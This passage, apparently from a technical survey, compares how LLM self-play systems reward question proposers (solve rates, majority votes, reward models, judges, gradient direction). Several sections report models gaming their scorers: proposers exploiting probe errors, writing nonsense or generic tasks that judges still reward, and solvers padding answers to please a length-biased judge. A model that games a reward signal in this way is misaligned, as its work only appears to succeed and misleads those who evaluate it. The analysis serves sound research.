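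Whichever target is right, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's solve rate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/8), which is 0.18 for a true solve rate of 1/2 and 0.12 for 1/8. Halving it would take four times as many attempts. A question with a true solve rate of 1/2 is solved exactly four times in only 27 per cent of cases. In 29 per cent of cases it is solved at most twice or at least six times, and R-Zero's formula then gives half the maximum reward or less. The question's average reward is therefore 0.73 instead of 1. This is still well above the average of 0.25 for a question with a solve rate of 1/8, so this noise slows the proposer's training more than it misdirects it.

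### Absolute Zero: questions that Python can check

Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles and builds every question from a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. Zhao and colleagues turn such triplets into questions in three ways:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the input, predict the output.
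- *Abduction*: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
- *Induction*: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

For the first two types, the proposer writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and the description. In each case the answer key comes from running code, so the solver's reward and the solve rate are both based on what the program does.

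The interpreter also checks that a program for a deduction or abduction question runs without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and returns the same output on two runs. Invalid proposals get a penalty. All valid questions go into a store, whatever reward they earned, and each prompt to the proposer includes a few of them with an instruction to write something different. The store can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

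The strongest results for a 7-billion-parameter model came from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which already had extra training on code. Its average over three coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the new training used only questions about code. The mean of the two averages, 50.4, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which other researchers had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. It led because it did fairly well in both subjects; several of the models trained on mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, the best of them 45.8. Some of the tests are very small. AIME has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score on that test.

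Among the coding models, larger ones gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on a collection of mathematics problems.

In one experiment with the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came without the learnability reward. The full system raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer as usual but trained only the solver, the score reached 45.4, which is 5.6 of the 7 points gained. Leaving the earlier examples out of the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. The researchers comment that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of the system for now, and suggest that the two roles may interfere when they share one model.

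### R-Zero: questions marked by vote

R-Zero applies the idea to mathematics questions in plain language, where no interpreter supplies the answer. It starts with two separate copies of the same model and trains them in turn.

First, the proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. Its prompt contains no examples and asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times, and the share of attempts that match the pseudo-label is *p* in the even-odds formula. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) makes clear that this share measures agreement with the majority, although Huang and colleagues call it the solver's accuracy.

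To penalize repetition, a program groups questions whose wording overlaps heavily and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group. If a quarter of the questions in the batch are near-copies of one another, each of them loses 0.25. Rewards can't go below zero, and a question in the wrong format gets zero.

Next, the updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A gate keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the majority. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions and their pseudo-labels, and the next round begins.

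The table shows two Qwen models' average scores on seven mathematics tests, with two estimates of how many pseudo-labels were right. For one estimate, Huang and colleagues treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. For the other, on the smaller Qwen model, they used Google's Gemini.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base score | Qwen3-8B-Base score | Labels right, by GPT-4o (%) | Labels right, by Gemini (%) |
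|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 79 | 71.0 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 69 | 56.2 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 63 | 48.8 |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | – | – | 42.2 |

The first round brings most of the improvement. In that round, training the proposer added 3.7 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, compared with using questions from an untrained one. This is better evidence for rewarding the proposer than Absolute Zero provides, though the reward includes the repetition penalty and the comparison doesn't separate the two. On two models derived from Llama, the trained proposer's advantage in the first round was below one point. (Huang and colleagues give a starting score of 42.6 for the smaller Qwen model, but the seven test scores they list for it average 39.5, so the total gain is uncertain.)

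The questions got harder, as intended. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly and 47 per cent of the third round's. The pseudo-labels became less accurate at the same time. The two estimates of their accuracy differ by 8 to 14 points at the same stage, and each depends on another model's answers, so the exact level is doubtful, but both fall steadily.

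Huang and colleagues give evidence that these bad labels do not fully explain the fall in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when Gemini judged 70.6 per cent of its labels correct, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8 per cent were correct. A version with one set of weights for both roles also peaked in the first round, and its labels were less accurate than those of the two-model version at every stage. The researchers suggest that a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

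### Hard or ambiguous

A low solve rate has a fairly clear meaning in Absolute Zero. In R-Zero, a question earns the full reward when half the answers agree, and this can happen for quite different reasons. Suppose the solver answers three questions ten times each:

- A hard but clear problem gets the right answer five times and five different wrong answers.
- "In how many ways can three friends share six sweets?" gets 28 five times, from attempts that treat the sweets as identical, and 729 five times, from attempts that treat them as different.
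- A clear problem with a tempting mistake gets the right answer five times and the same wrong answer five times.

The largest share is one half in every case, so each question passes the gate and earns the full reward before the repetition penalty. Looking at the other answers would distinguish the first problem, where they are scattered, from the other two. Those two have identical counts, so no formula that uses only the vote counts can distinguish an ambiguous question from a clear one that often gets the same wrong answer.

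Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and their gate removes questions on which fewer than three answers agree. This filters out questions with many readings, but a question with two equally natural readings falls in the middle of the range the gate accepts, where the proposer's reward is highest.

Ambiguous questions may also keep earning the reward for longer than hard ones. As the solver gets better at mathematics, hard problems become easy and no longer earn the reward, but a solver that is excellent at counting can still read the question about sweets in two ways. The reward for that question falls only once the solver has learned to prefer one reading. It is unknown how often ambiguity earned the reward in R-Zero. The pseudo-labels became less accurate, which could mean that ambiguous questions became more common, but harder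 questions would produce the same decline.

Using a program to supply the right answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Python code can be ambiguous too, for instance when its output depends on the order in which a set prints. Absolute Zero checks for identical outputs to exclude such programs. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that without this kind of check in a similar system, ambiguous programs filled the training pool and even rewards based on real execution became uninformative. Induction questions can also be ambiguous, because many programs can fit a handful of examples. Absolute Zero relies on the proposer's description to indicate which program is meant, but places no constraint on what the description contains. If the description is vague, the solver will often fail on the hidden examples, and the question will count as hard.

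Later systems have kept R-Zero's formula and added to it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) combines it with a diagnosis of what the solver needs to practise, and describes the formula as peaking at 50 per cent self-consistency. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several variants of the solver. The variants could also disagree because a question is ambiguous, so this doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, objects that the score measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question calls for a tool or would improve the solver's use of one.

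### Putting one formula into the other system

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested the shape of the reward by replacing 1 − p in Absolute Zero with the even-odds formula. They left the rest of the system unchanged, with Python still checking the answers. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent, and the randomness of the model's output hardly changed. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of that system.

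The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Chae and colleagues tested one system with two coding models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a difference of 2 per cent could be chance variation between runs. They also compared one learnability reward with another, so the result is weak evidence about whether having such a reward helps. If each solve rate comes from eight attempts, the two formulas are not very different, since on average one gives its highest reward at a solve rate of 26 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. R-Zero also applies the formula to agreement, which Absolute Zero never uses.

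The test does suggest that the reward's exact shape matters little in Absolute Zero. That fits the earlier finding that the system lost only 1.4 points without any proposer training.

The original reward seems to make questions harder. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction questions from different stages of training, had the models answer each one eight times, and found that later questions were harder. They also measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. The trained model did better than the untrained one when given few attempts. The untrained model did better when given many, but this difference was not statistically significant. So training may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

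### Predicting the solve rate without running the solver

Solve rates are quick to estimate when an attempt takes seconds. But in software engineering, where the solver has to explore a repository, edit files and run tests, a single attempt can take tens of minutes. Eight attempts at every proposed question would then make training the proposer impractical. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attempts with a prediction. Its method, PROPEL, uses a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

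Wolf and colleagues have an untrained proposer write a pool of questions and run the solver on them. A question gets a positive label if the solver succeeds on one, two or three of eight attempts, a range they take from earlier work on self-play with software bugs. This target is harder than R-Zero's, and a question the solver gets right half the time counts as too easy. They then pass each question through a frozen copy of the proposer and train the probe to predict the label from that copy's activations.

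From then on, training needs no solver. The proposer writes a question, a simple check rejects it if it is invalid, and otherwise the frozen copy processes it once. The probe's score is the reward. Because the copy never changes, the proposer can raise the score only by changing the text of the question, not by altering its own activations.

For a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of Absolute Zero-style induction questions in the target range rose from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent. Building the probe took about 22,600 attempts by the solver. Wolf and colleagues also trained a proposer on real attempts, but it needed about 53,700 of them and reached only 14.0 per cent.

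Surprisingly, the probes' predictions worked better as rewards than the signal they predict, even though the probes scored only 59 to 66 per cent on balanced tests, where guessing scores 50. One likely reason is that the real signal was a yes or no that came out "no" for about nine questions in ten, so it seldom distinguished between the questions in a group, whereas the probe gives every question a slightly different score. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the gains tracked how much a probe's scores varied across questions more closely than how accurate it was.

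The probe's mistakes also let the proposer score highly without writing useful questions. In the same experiment, the share of questions on the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32 to 74 per cent. The proposer had learned to write mostly one kind of question that the probe scored highly. Training against the lower score of two probes reduced the topic's share only to 69 per cent, and the share of questions in the target range fell to 17.3 per cent.

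A better remedy was to train a second probe to recognise the first probe's false positives, which were questions it had scored highly but whose real solve rate was outside the target range. When the reward was the lower of the two probes' scores, the most common topic made up 32 per cent of questions, about the same as before training, and 15.3 per cent of questions fell in the target range. That result comes from a single run. The second probe did not work alone, because the proposer switched to trivial exercises on text strings, and the solver got 89 per cent of them right on all eight attempts.

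The software experiments show a different weakness. The proposer plants bugs in real repositories, and a solver gets three attempts to fix each one. The probe taught the proposer to avoid easy bugs, but most of the bugs that replaced them were too hard for the solver. On repositories that the proposer had not trained on, the share of bugs that the solver fixed on some attempts but not all rose from 9.8 to 19.6 per cent, while the share it never fixed rose from 18 to 61 per cent.

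These figures measure how many questions have the intended difficulty, but not what a solver learns from them. The probe also depends on the solver that supplied its labels. Wolf and colleagues kept that solver fixed, but in self-play it improves every round, so the labels would need to be updated with new attempts.

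## Preference models and judges: rewarding questions by a score

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so solve rates and majority votes don't suit them. Two good replies to "write to my landlord about the broken boiler" may not share a sentence. To use self-play on such requests, researchers replace the right-or-wrong mark with a score from a reward model or a judge.

Some systems score the solver's answers to a request and base the proposer's reward on those scores. Others ask a judge to rate the request itself.

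A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which limits what its scores mean. In the common version, scores r₁ and r₂ mean that the first answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so this training doesn't determine whether a 6 on one prompt is better than a 4 on another. Some reward models also learn from absolute ratings, which helps make scores comparable across prompts. Still, a proposer reward is more reliable when it compares answers to the same prompt than when it compares scores across prompts.

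### eva: the gap between the best and worst answers

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, compare answers to the same prompt. In their system, eva, the solver writes several answers to a prompt *x*, a reward model scores them, and the gap between the best and worst scores measures how informative the prompt is:

info(x) = highest score − lowest score

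This is a rough estimate of regret, the reward that Dennis and colleagues gave their maze designer, with the best of the solver's own answers in place of a second agent's score. The estimate therefore misses anything the solver never manages to write. (When the solver trains on fresh answers at every step, eva subtracts the average score instead of the lowest.)

The gap also suits the way the solver learns. In the main experiments, the solver trains by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one relatively more likely. eva uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the pair. If all the answers score about the same, the solver learns little from the pair, and eva treats the prompt as uninformative.

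Ye and colleagues don't train the proposer on this quantity, because they expected that to be unstable. Instead, eva samples prompts with probability proportional to their gaps, and a language model rewrites the sampled prompts into new ones. The starting prompts come from UltraFeedback, a collection written mostly by people.

The experiments with eva used Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, and 10,000 starting prompts. The hardest test was Arena-Hard, in which a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers to 500 difficult requests from real users with those of an older GPT-4. One round of DPO raised the win rate from 41.3 to 51.6 per cent. A second round on eva's prompts raised it to 60.1 per cent, about the same as the 59.8 per cent reached by a second round on new UltraFeedback prompts.

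Ye and colleagues also varied how eva chose the prompts to rewrite.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard win rate after the second round (%) |
|---|---|
| Widest gap between best and worst answer | 60.1 |
| Highest average score | 58.5 |
| None (chosen at random) | 57.5 |
| Lowest average score | 56.7 |
| Highest variance of scores | 54.8 |
| Narrowest gap | 52.3 |

Rewriting prompts chosen at random brought 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained in the second round. Using the gap to choose them added the other 2.6, a small gain on a test of 500 prompts, where sampling error is about two points. The result for variance is odd, because prompts with a wide gap nearly always have a high variance too. Weighting by variance concentrates training on fewer prompts, since variance grows with the square of the gap, but taking only the prompts with the widest gaps also does this and still reached 59.5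 per cent. Some of the differences in the table are therefore probably noise. The best evidence that the score is useful is the difference of nearly eight points between the prompts with the widest gaps and those with the narrowest.

The method relies on the reward model throughout. Its gains on another test grew as Ye and colleagues used better reward models. They also warn that eva can produce prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, in which case a fixed reward model would need further training.

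### Language Self-Play: paying for low scores

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, start with no prompts at all and train the proposer directly. One model plays both roles. For each prompt *q*, the solver writes *G* answers, a reward model scores them, and V(q) is the average score. The proposer's reward is −V(q), so it gains exactly when the solver does badly. As in GRPO, training compares each prompt with the others in its batch:

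proposer's advantage = (average of V over the batch) − V(q)

Suppose the proposer writes three prompts and the reward model scores four answers to each out of ten.

| Prompt | Scores | −V(q) | eva's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why bread rises | 7, 8, 8, 9 | −8 | 2 |
| Refuse a customer's refund without losing the customer | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −5 | 6 |
| List the corners of Tuesday in order of weight | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |

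The batch average of V is 4.67, so the nonsensical prompt about Tuesday gets an advantage of +3.67, the refund letter −0.33 and the bread question −3.33. Training makes the proposer more likely to write prompts like the nonsensical one, although the solver learns nothing from it because its four answers score the same. The solver would learn the most from the refund letter, but the update makes the proposer slightly less likely to write prompts like it. This happens because the reward is higher when the answers score lower, and a prompt that nobody could answer well gets the lowest scores.

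eva will not select the nonsensical prompt unless the reward model scores nonsense erratically. Four equally pointless answers might get 1, 2, 3 and 8 because one of them is long and well laid out. The gap would then be 7, the widest in the batch, and the solver would train on a meaningless preference. Training the proposer to widen the gap would reward it for writing prompts like this. eva does not train its proposer that way, which limits the damage.

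In eva's ablation, favouring prompts with the lowest average score did slightly worse than choosing prompts at random, which is a further reason to doubt rewards for low scores. The test selected existing prompts and didn't train a proposer, so it is only indirect evidence about Language Self-Play.

Kuba and colleagues use two safeguards. One is a penalty for drifting from the original model, which they say keeps the proposer from writing meaningless strings. Even with this penalty, the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense" in some experiments. In their example, which used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver came to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful.

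The other safeguard is a quality score from the original model, which gives each prompt and answer up to seven points, one for each criterion it judges the pair to meet. The solver's reward becomes the reward model's score plus these points, and the proposer's becomes −V(q) plus the average number of points. If the three prompts above got 7, 6 and 1 points, the proposer's rewards would be −1 for bread, +1 for the refund letter and 0 for Tuesday, so the useful prompt would now rank first. But if the original model gave the answers about Tuesday 3 points, perhaps because they were clear and pleasantly written, the nonsense prompt would again rank first, with +2.

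That could easily happen, because only two of the seven criteria concern the prompt (whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is clear and specific), while the other five concern the answer. The proposer loses reward when the reward model rates an answer highly and gains reward when the original model does, so it earns the most from prompts on which their ratings differ. Some of those prompts will be hard in a useful way, while others will only expose a quirk in one of the scorers. Kuba and colleagues don't test a version with only the two prompt criteria.

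They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Ties count separately, so the original model would win about a third of the time against itself.

| Training | Win rate from the original model (%) | Win rate after GRPO on existing prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing prompts | 40.9 | – |
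| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6 | 43.1 |

Starting from the original model, self-play without any prompts did about as well as training on existing prompts, and the quality score made no clear difference. When self-play was used as a second stage, it raised the win rate by 2.2 points with the quality score but lowered it without the score. Much of that gain came from Vicuna, a conversational subset, where the win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent. Results fell on Koala, a subset of typical chatbot requests, probably because the proposer had settled into a structured style.

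Kuba and colleagues say that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". Their win rates compare finished models, though, and don't show performance over a long run. The choice of reward model also affected the results. With the OpenAssistant reward model, rewards rose in training but AlpacaEval results did not improve under any method, so the published results use a reward model from the Skywork series instead.

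The proposer's sample prompts became more extreme as training went on. The sample after 500 iterations was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. The one after 1,000 requested instructions for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one scuba tank, and the one after 1,500 requested a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver answered the last two by noting that the task was probably impossible and then sketching something anyway. The prompts are coherent, but they suggest that the proposer was getting low scores by requesting things nobody could do.

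### Multi-Agent Evolve: rating the question itself

If low scores can come from bad questions, one remedy is to ask a judge about the question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as proposer, solver and judge, and update its weights from all three roles together. The proposer's reward has three equal parts:

reward = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

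Quality is the judge's rating of the question. The judge rates from 1 to 10, and the system converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to reserve the top band for clear, solvable questions and the bottom band for impossible or contradictory ones. The system excludes any question with a quality below 0.7 from the training pool. Difficulty is 1 minus the judge's average rating of five answers to the question. Format measures whether the question appears once between the right tags.

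A nonsensical question can still receive a substantial reward. With a quality of 0.1, a difficulty of 0.9 and correct tags, it gets 0.67, almost as much as the 0.70 for a clear but easy question with a quality of 1 and a difficulty of 0.1. The gate stops the solver from training on the nonsensical question, but the proposer still receives the reward for writing it. The proposer is steered away from nonsense by the higher reward for a clear and moderately hard question, which gets 0.80 if its quality is 0.9 and its difficulty is 0.5.

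The judge's instructions also put any "too open-ended" question in the bottom score band. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that with poorly chosen prompts and settings, the proposer could end up writing only open-ended writing tasks, and the model then did worse on most tests. The system therefore extends self-play to general knowledge and everyday reasoning, but mostly to questions with definite answers, and it does little to train the model to write letters and essays.

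The best version, which started with 967 existing questions without their answers, raised the average score across 22 tests from 55.3 to 59.9. A version that started with 16 questions written by the model reached 58.5, compared with 57.7 for Absolute Zero. This comparison is rough because Chen, Wang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 100 steps and list 300 for their own system.

Removing parts of the best version gave these averages:

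| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 |
| No format reward | 59.4 |
| No training for the proposer role | 57.9 |
| No training for the solver role | 57.8 |
| No training for the judge role | 57.2 |
| No quality gate | 56.2 |

Removing the gate hurt most, and nearly all of the loss was on the eight tests unlike the starting questions. Without any training as a solver, the model still gained 2.5 of the 4.5 points. Because the roles share weights, practice at writing and judging questions, or just at following the format, must have improved its answers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the full gain came from practising on better questions.

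### SCOPE: a judge that writes its own marking scheme

A single overall rating gives a judge a lot of room for error. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score separate criteria and gives it information that the solver lacks. A proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes an open-ended task, such as a summary, a plan or an essay. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, also sees the article and writes a rubric of three to five criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. The judge marks each answer 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.

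The judge rates the task itself only as pass or fail. To pass, a task must name people, places or works that a reader could identify, and it must relate to the article. A task that fails gets no reward for difficulty. For one that passes, the difficulty reward is R-Zero's formula with the average rubric score, *g*, in place of the solve rate, so it peaks when *g* is one half. The proposer also gets a smaller reward for format. Before the solver trains, a filter removes tasks with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8.

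The formula fits rubrics less well than it fits right-or-wrong answers. If half the attempts at a mathematics problem are right, the marks must differ, but an average rubric score of one half can mean that every answer met the same two criteria out of four. The proposer then earns the full reward, even though the rubric gives the solver no reason to prefer one answer to another. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that g(1 − g) is only an upper limit on the variance of the scores.

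The experiments compared three models, each trained for three rounds, with models trained by GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts, most of which came with rubrics from stronger models. The first three columns of results are averages over eight open-ended tests, which GPT-5.4 mini marked.

| Model | Before | SCOPE | Curated prompts | Short factual questions, before and after SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
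| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 45.9 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 → 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 40.0 → 49.2 |

The last column covers factual questions, which have known answers and are of a kind SCOPE never trained on. The solver's gain there can't come only from learning to please judges, as a gain on open-ended tests could. Some of the gain on factual questions must come from learning to use the search tool.

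Two ablations on Qwen3-8B show how the models exploit the judge when safeguards are removed. Without the pass-or-fail checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still received middling rubric scores, and the open-ended average fell to 37.4, just below its starting value. This is the clearest case among these systems of a proposer exploiting its scorer. In the other ablation, Kwan and colleagues removed a penalty on long answers. The judge tends to score longer answers higher, so the solver wrote longer and longer answers and cut its reasoning to make room for them, and the average fell to 32.8.

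### Whether a judge catches its own model's mistakes

All this assumes that a judge can detect a question's flaws even when the same base model wrote the question. The ablations show that it can detect some of them. The gate in Multi-Agent Evolve and the checks in SCOPE both improved results using judges that came from the same base model as the proposer. The relevance and clarity scores that kept Bailey and colleagues' theorems from becoming convoluted also came from such a judge. Recognising a missing question or an irrelevant task seems easier than avoiding these faults while being rewarded for difficulty.

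A judge can miss subtler faults. Chen, Wang and colleagues print a question that their judge rated highly, which asks which of four salt solutions best soothes a sore throat, given that the mixture must lose its bitterness and keep a neutral pH. Two of the options add baking soda to salt water. But salt water is already roughly neutral and baking soda makes it alkaline, so the question rests on a mistake. A model that has wrongly learned that baking soda neutralises salt water could write this question, answer it and approve it. One example can't show how common such cases are, and neither can the ablations, which measure the solver's final scores and not how many bad questions the judge approved.

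The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve also changes during training. It is rewarded only for giving its score in the right format, so nothing corrects it if it becomes more lenient. A version with a frozen judge would test this, but the version without judge training doesn't, because training on the other two roles still changes the weights they share with the judge.

SCOPE's judge can't drift, and the article gives it facts that the solver must find for itself. Kwan and colleagues tested how good the judge needs to be by trying Qwen3 models of different sizes. Varying the model that graded answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the open-ended average by only 0.7 points. Replacing the usual 8-billion model that wrote the rubrics with the 4-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using the 32-billion one raised it by only 0.5. For a task about a proposed sports arena, the 4-billion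 model's rubric required "key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic could supply. The 8-billion model's rubric required the $150 million cost and the 2001 proposal.

The test covered only the second round of solver training. In the other ablations, the versions without safeguards also performed comparably through the second round and collapsed only in the third, so one round may be too short to expose a poor judge's weaknesses. Every judge was a Qwen3 model, and although the larger ones may have more knowledge, they probably share many of the smaller ones' tendencies.

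Testing for shared faults would need a judge from another model family, or people, to rate the same questions. It would also need a control for difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may approve its own model's bad answer simply because the problem is hard. It therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than an equally poor one from another model. The same comparison would work for questions, but neither Multi-Agent Evolve nor SCOPE makes it.

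*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the other two roles, on the grounds that a fixed judge limits how far they can improve. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, it doesn't use the judge's own ratings as labels. One kind of training pair treats the solver's answer to a task as better than the proposer's, which is safe only while training has in fact made the solver better. Replacing the judge with one from another model family may not be enough either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play against judges without reference answers produces persuasive errors that judges from other families also accept as correct.

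## Gradient size and direction: rewarding questions by the update they cause

Gradients show more directly than solve rates, votes or judges' scores how training on a question would change the solver. The solver's *loss* on a question paired with a correct answer is a number that rises as the probability the solver gives that answer falls. The gradient lists, for each of the solver's parameters, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

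A reward could use the gradient's size (its length as a vector, or norm), which measures how strongly a question would change the solver's parameters, or the gradient's direction, which shows which way they would change.

### Why size looked like a sign of learning

A question with a gradient near zero leaves the solver almost unchanged, so a large gradient seems to mean that there is a lot to learn. Graves and colleagues made this precise. If *g* is the gradient of a training example and η is the step size, one step lowers the loss on that example by about

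η‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the size of *g*. They call the squared size *gradient prediction gain*. It approximates the drop in error on the example the network has just trained on, and saves the extra computation of measuring that error again.

The formula covers only the example itself, and the same step may raise the loss on everything else. Graves and colleagues also point out that rewarding gradient size favours tasks with a noisy loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the model already predicts heads with a probability of 0.8. The model can't do any better, but every toss still produces a gradient. Measured on the model's log-odds for heads, the gradient is −0.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. These values average to zero over many tosses, but their squares average 0.16. A proposer rewarded for gradient size could therefore do well by writing questions whose answers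 are partly random.

In *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals*, Campbell and Yoon (2023) rewarded a teacher for raw gradient size, though not with language models. Their teacher chose starting positions for a student that learned to move through mazes or to move a ball with a simulated robot hand. One version of the reward averaged the sizes of the student's gradients over an episode. The other added the gradients and took the size of the total, so gradients in opposite directions cancelled.

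In the simpler maze, students with either teacher learned faster than a student without one. In the harder maze, no student learned much. With the robot hand, the student whose teacher was rewarded for average gradient size did best, even though its gradients were the smallest at the start. Campbell and Yoon suggest that these smaller gradients pointed in a better direction, which is a reason to doubt that gradient size is the right quantity to reward.

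For language models, researchers have mostly used gradient size to choose among existing problems. Sundaram and colleagues describe curriculum methods that select prompts or categories of problem using gradient norms or estimates of advantage. Choosing from a fixed collection is safer than rewarding a proposer for large gradients, because the collection contains a limited number of strange questions with large gradients, while a proposer can learn to write more of them.

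### Which self-play systems reward size

Sundaram and colleagues list "gradient magnitudes" among the proxies in five self-play systems, but they don't say which system uses them, and none of the five appears to. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Chen and colleagues' system base their rewards on how often answers are right or agree. Language Self-Play uses a reward model's scores, and SeRL doesn't train its proposer.

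The objections to rewarding raw gradient size apply to a method that no published self-play system for language models seems to use for its proposer. Sundaram and colleagues may have had the learnability reward in mind, since Chae and colleagues cite earlier work that links solve rates near one half to strong gradients. Recent systems reward the gradient's direction rather than its size.

### From size to direction

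To reward direction, one needs something to aim at. Take some target problems, and let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the solver's average loss on them. If the solver takes a small step on a question with gradient *g*, the target loss changes by about

−η (g · gₜ)

The dot product g · gₜ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. A positive value means training on the question should also help with the target problems. Zero means no effect, and a negative value means harm.

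For a hypothetical solver with two parameters, a target gradient of (1, 0) and a step size of 0.1, three questions compare as follows.

| Question's gradient | Size | Dot product | Cosine | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | −1 | +0.2 |

Only the question with gradient (0.5, 0) helps, but it gets the lowest reward when the reward is gradient size. The question with gradient (0, 3) gets the highest reward, and it changes a parameter unrelated to the target. The second highest goes to the question with gradient (−2, 0), which makes the solver worse.

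The cosine is the dot product divided by the sizes of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them. A question with gradient (3, 4) would lower the target loss by 0.3, six times as much as one with gradient (0.5, 0), but its cosine is only 0.6. A question with gradient (0.001, 0) has a cosine of 1, the highest possible, although training on it would barely lower the target loss.

The dot product better estimates the effect of one small step, but both systems below use the cosine. This is because a proposer could raise the dot product just by making gradients larger, for instance with questions that need long or complicated answers. The cosine prevents this by ignoring gradient size, but it can therefore score a negligible update as highly as a useful one.

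Both scores also rely on the approximation, which assumes one small step on one question. Real training takes many steps, each on a batch of questions, so a question's effect can depend on the other questions the solver trains on.

### CompassPlay: coding questions aimed at mathematics

*CompassPlay* (2026) puts the cosine into Absolute Zero's coding system. The model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and only the proposer's reward changes.

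The target is a fixed set of 32 problems from the MATH training collection, with their worked solutions. The proposer never sees these problems, and the solver never trains on them. At each training step, the system uses the solver's current parameters to compute the average gradient over all 32 problems, then compares each new question's gradient with it.

The system computes a question's gradient, over all of the model's parameters, from the solver's loss on an answer that Python has already confirmed. This takes one forward and one backward pass, with no new attempts and no change to the solver. The solver still makes eight attempts at each question, because only questions it gets right on some attempts but not all can receive the cosine reward. The rest get a fixed penalty. This rule also limits negligible updates, since it excludes questions the solver has fully mastered.

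The gradient in the reward differs slightly from the one that trains the solver, because the reward uses the loss on a known answer, while the solver learns by reinforcement from its own right and wrong attempts. *CompassPlay* tested a closer match by estimating both gradients from scored attempts. With the same random seed, 200 steps then took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Accuracy was lower for the same number of GPU-hours, probably because an estimate from a few attempts varies much more than the loss on a fixed answer.

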